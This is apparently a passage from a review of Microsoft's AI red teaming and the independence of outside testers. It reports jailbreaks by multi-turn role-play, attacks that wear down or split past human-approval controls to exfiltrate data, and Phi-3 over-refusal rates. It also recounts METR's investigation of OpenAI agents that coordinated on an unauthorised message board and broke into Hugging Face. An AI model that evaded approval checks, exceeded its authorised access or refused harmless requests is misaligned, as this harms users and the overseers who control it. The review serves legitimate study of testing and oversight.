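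This work supports the critics on measurement and takes up Feffer and colleagues' point about harms that people define differently. Its criticism doesn't apply to much of what the Microsoft AI Red Team does, because Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour. A single harmful reply can prove that a problem exists. Using a collection of such replies to claim that one product is safer than another is a problem, but "Lessons" makes no such claim about its cases.

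### The cases against the critics' minimums

The five cases in "Lessons" leave out most of the four things that Feffer and colleagues want in every public report. None gives the cost or the criteria for success that the team had set beforehand. The paper reports a fix for the video case, but not for the scam, the distressed user, the image generator or the model that could be jailbroken with a picture containing text. It also doesn't name the tested products, so readers can't look up other evaluations of them.

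Feffer and colleagues wrote their list for reports on particular exercises, so it is a demanding test for a paper that sets out to teach general lessons. Microsoft may also have had good security reasons for hiding product names, but those reasons don't explain why it left out the number of hours or the definition of success. Like their critics, Bullwinkel and colleagues want organisations to communicate their red teaming methods and findings clearly, and they list how to standardise red teaming for that purpose as an open question.

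### What happened after the tests of Phi-3

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider et al., 2024), an earlier Microsoft paper that Siva Kumar co-authored, covers follow-up in much more detail. It describes the "break-fix" cycle the company used to prepare a family of small language models for release. One team trained the model on safety data, ran benchmarks and passed a release candidate to the red team. The red team attacked it and reported the weaknesses, the trainers prepared new data to correct them, and the cycle began again.

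The red team played two kinds of user. One simply asked for harmful content, and the other tried known jailbreaks or led up to the request over several messages. The testers used PyRIT for much of the work, checked its scores by hand and corrected them where necessary. After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to a set of the red team's prompts than before.

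Most of the cases in "Lessons" lack this kind of before-and-after evidence. It shows that developers acted on the red team's findings, but it's weaker evidence that the models became 75% safer in ordinary use. The red team wrote its prompts to provoke failures, and Haider and colleagues point out that this inflates the percentages both before and after. The trainers also prepared data to correct the specific risks the red team reported, so a test on the red team's prompts may mainly show that they fixed the known faults. New attacks from another team would have been a harder test.

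The paper also reports benchmark results, including some unflattering ones. On one test, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the unsafe requests but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused fewer of both, at 79% and 12.4%. Feffer and colleagues had complained about models that refuse harmless requests, and these figures let readers see how much more often the more cautious model did so.

The cycle also left some weaknesses in place. The red team later tested Phi-3.5-MoE, a newer model in the series, and found that it resisted common jailbreaks in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. But role-playing over several messages still got the model to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages.

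### AI agents

The team has since turned to AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. In April 2025 it published a list of the ways agents can fail, which it revised after a year of testing agents in use. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories to the list. The tests confirmed some of the team's earlier predictions and contradicted others.

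Testers most consistently exploited weaknesses in the controls that require a person to approve an agent's actions. In some tests they wore people down with repeated approval requests, and in others they split a harmful plan into steps that each looked harmless. Some attacks needed no human action after the agent had started, and ended with the agent sending out private data or giving the attacker access to other systems.

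Microsoft says that testing the model alone will not reveal these problems and that testers have to follow a task from beginning to end. CSET had made much the same complaint about testing models in isolation. Microsoft's announcement is less helpful on measurement, because it describes how often attacks succeeded in phrases such as "very high frequency" and gives no number of attempts or failures. Readers therefore can't tell whether agents became harder to attack during the year.

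## Who does the testing and who can act on it

Better measurement would not settle what happens after a bad result. That depends on how independent the testers are, which comes down to five separate questions:

- who chooses what to test
- who has access to the model or product, and how early
- who pays
- who may publish the findings
- who can delay or stop a release

Feffer and colleagues' argument about why red teaming might never stop a release is mostly about the power to delay one.

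### Finding, fixing and releasing at Microsoft

Bullwinkel and colleagues explain in a caption that the red team is "tasked only with identifying risks", while product teams have the resources to develop fixes. This division makes sense because the engineers who built a product know how to change it without breaking something else, and testers who don't have to make the repairs have less reason to play down the faults. But product teams also have launch dates to meet, and "Lessons" doesn't explain what happens when a team disputes a finding or puts off a repair, or who can stop a release.

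Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) specifies who tests the company's most capable models and who can act on the results. Staff test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and rate the risk from each as low, medium, high or critical. If a rating is high or critical, they add safeguards and test again. They then send the results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance. In the recommendation, staff must argue that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh it and that the company can release the model securely.

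The executives or their delegates make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff tried in good faith to find out everything the model could do. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk it can't sufficiently reduce.

The red team can therefore supply evidence against a release, but it cannot veto one under the framework. The promise to pause is also limited. Microsoft has not yet set thresholds for two of the five capabilities the framework tracks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The framework covers only Microsoft's own frontier models and those it has substantially retrained. It would probably not apply if a Copilot product built on a lightly adapted OpenAI model leaked a customer's email.

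Microsoft handles such products through a wider set of reviews. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for expert guidance between July 2025 and June 2026. The company also reviewed more than 450 "sensitive uses", such as systems that could injure people or affect their access to healthcare. The AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, so even if some covered several products, it probably tested only a small share of the total. The report's account of release decisions doesn't include the number of products the reviewers delayed or rejected.

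One of its case studies covers Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings. The red team helped reviewers identify the main risks, including prompt injection. The product team then ran its own evaluations and added safeguards. Cowork now asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft offered it to a limited group in March 2026 and released it generally in June. The testers' concerns evidently affected the design, but Microsoft reports only "a higher degree of resistance" to the attacks and gives no success rates.

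*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' published policies and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Microsoft scored 25% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, compared with a median of zero and 75% for Anthropic. Microsoft's 2026 framework, published after the review, does identify who decides, but only by rank.

In 2023 Microsoft told the UK government that it reviewed frontier models before release together with OpenAI, through a joint board, according to a summary in AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023). The 2026 framework doesn't mention that board.

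### What EXTRA adds

Siva Kumar concedes much to the critics in his announcement of EXTRA. He writes that most safety testing "still happens inside the walls of individual organizations" and that no internal team can supply all the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge it requires. He says outside expertise is essential in many cases.

One of EXTRA's two parts is a set of unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. Some labs study how people could attack or misuse AI systems, and others study how AI could help defenders. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, and Pistorius (2026) reports the same amount for the University of Washington in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*. If every lab received that much, the gifts totaled $450,000. A gift of $25,000 is useful to a small research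 group, but it would not pay for a long investigation of a frontier product.

The labs choose their own questions, and Microsoft asks for no deliverables. But Microsoft chooses who gets the money, and Siva Kumar doesn't explain how. Tseng, for instance, had just finished a fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she contributed to the company's safety work. Such connections are common in a small field, and a gift without conditions gives the donor little control. Still, a lab that hopes for another gift might hesitate to embarrass Microsoft.

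Siva Kumar does not promise the labs access to unreleased models or internal records. He quotes Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, who says that partnerships give researchers access to frontier technology, but Papernot is speaking of partnerships in general. The announcement mentions neither a restriction on publishing nor a guarantee of it, and it gives the labs no say over releases.

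The other half is a network of specialists who will join Microsoft's own red teaming, such as people who know a particular language or kind of attack. They should work more closely with the products than the university labs do, but Microsoft will probably decide what they test, since it wants them to fill gaps in its own team. Siva Kumar doesn't say whether they will be paid, what happens if they advise against a release, or whether they may publish, so a specialist could find a serious fault and be unable to tell anyone outside the company.

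EXTRA is thus a better answer to the shortage of expertise than to the complaint about independence. Microsoft was already using outside evaluators. It reports working over the past year with ten firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. It also has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, whose evaluators can test its models and suggest improvements.

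Under the frontier framework, Microsoft employees who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to bring in outsiders. Those outsiders sometimes test the model and sometimes only review Microsoft's tests. Microsoft does not give them power to block a release.

### What inside and outside testers each do well

An internal team can start testing early. Microsoft's framework requires checks during and after a model's initial training, after further training, and before release. Internal testers can also read the code, question the engineers, and repeat an attack after the engineers have made a fix.

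Outsiders far outnumber a company's own testers, bring different knowledge and have no product to sell. Microsoft says outside researchers found that someone could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the log customers use to see who has opened what. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence of harm to customers and repaired the fault. The company had missed the fault, but only it had the records to check whether anyone had exploited it.

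### Legal risks for outside testers

Outsiders who test without permission also face the legal risks that Siva Kumar examined in his 2020 paper with Jonathon Penney, Bruce Schneier and Kendra Albert. US courts disagreed at the time about when someone "exceeds authorized access" to a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. On a broad reading, breaking a website's terms of use could count as doing so. The same experiment, such as copying a model by sending it many queries, might therefore have been lawful in only some parts of the country.

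Siva Kumar and his co-authors predicted that the Supreme Court would choose a narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States*, and argued that this would improve security in the long run. The court did so in June 2021, holding that people who are entitled to obtain information do not exceed their access merely by using it for an improper purpose. This reduced the risk of prosecution, but a company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

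Shayne Longpre and co-authors addressed these remaining risks in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. They also wanted protection against account suspensions, because a safety tester may type the same prompts as someone trying to misuse the model. In March 2024, more than 100 academics, technology executives and other experts signed an open letter urging AI companies to give independent safety research more support, as SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns* (2024) reported.

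*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group of co-authors, covers what happens after an outsider finds a flaw. It proposes standard flaw reports, company programmes for receiving them with legal protection for the sender, and a way to pass each report to every developer it may affect. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so telling only one developer may leave many users exposed. The two sets of proposals would make it safer for outsiders to test and publish, but would not let them stop a release.

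### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, criticised the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, but had no authority over it. He had no part in developing the tool, which is based on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and tested it in his spare time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). He found that harmless prompts could produce harmful images; "car accident", for example, sometimes produced a sexualised image of a woman. CNN's *Microsoft employee warns that the company's AI tool can generate offensive images* reports that he collected more than 200 worrying examples.

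In December 2023 Jones asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool, but it did not. He told the Associated Press that the company had first advised him to take his findings to OpenAI, which he did (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). He then posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn. He said a manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers demanded he delete it, and he did. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board.

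Microsoft replied that it appreciated Jones's testing and had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels". Jones said he had already spent three months trying to get the problems addressed. The Decoder reports that he had contacted the Office of Responsible AI and spoken with Copilot Designer's senior managers. He wanted an independent review of how Microsoft handles reports of AI incidents, which would have tested the company's claim that its channels were robust.

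Within two days of his letters, Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts he had complained about, including "pro choice" and "four twenty". Other prompts still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. A spokesperson said the company constantly adjusts its filters, so the publicity may not have caused the change.

Jones also said that ChatGPT's safeguards prevented many of these images, although ChatGPT and Copilot Designer used the same OpenAI model. If so, testing DALL-E 3 alone would not have shown how Copilot Designer behaved, and sending him to OpenAI would have dealt with only part of the problem. A system that passed each report to every affected developer, as Longpre and co-authors proposed a year later, would have suited his case well.

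His story doesn't show whether the Microsoft AI Red Team tested the product or, if it did, what it found. Microsoft has since updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI concerns, and in its 2026 framework it promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. These measures help an employee report a fault inside the company, but the framework doesn't address whether the employee may publish it.

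### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then let METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

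The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more data. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's infrastructure themselves.

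METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI asked to add. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went or whether the planned repairs would work. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models for its analysis. That is almost as much as the EXTRA gifts would total if every lab received $25,000.

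METR could publish its conclusions and describe the terms of its access, while OpenAI could remove other non-public information. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR says the redactions removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted in its report. It also admits that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that not wanting to discourage future invitations influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

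METR's investigation shows that a company can give outsiders sensitive records and let them publish unflattering results. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI invited METR after the event, and the agreement gave METR no authority over the model's future use.

METR has called for broader investigations that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and examine whether a developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board,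 which examines American air crashes. The commenter suggested that the law might have to require this after serious incidents. The board makes recommendations, but a separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, decides whether planes may fly.
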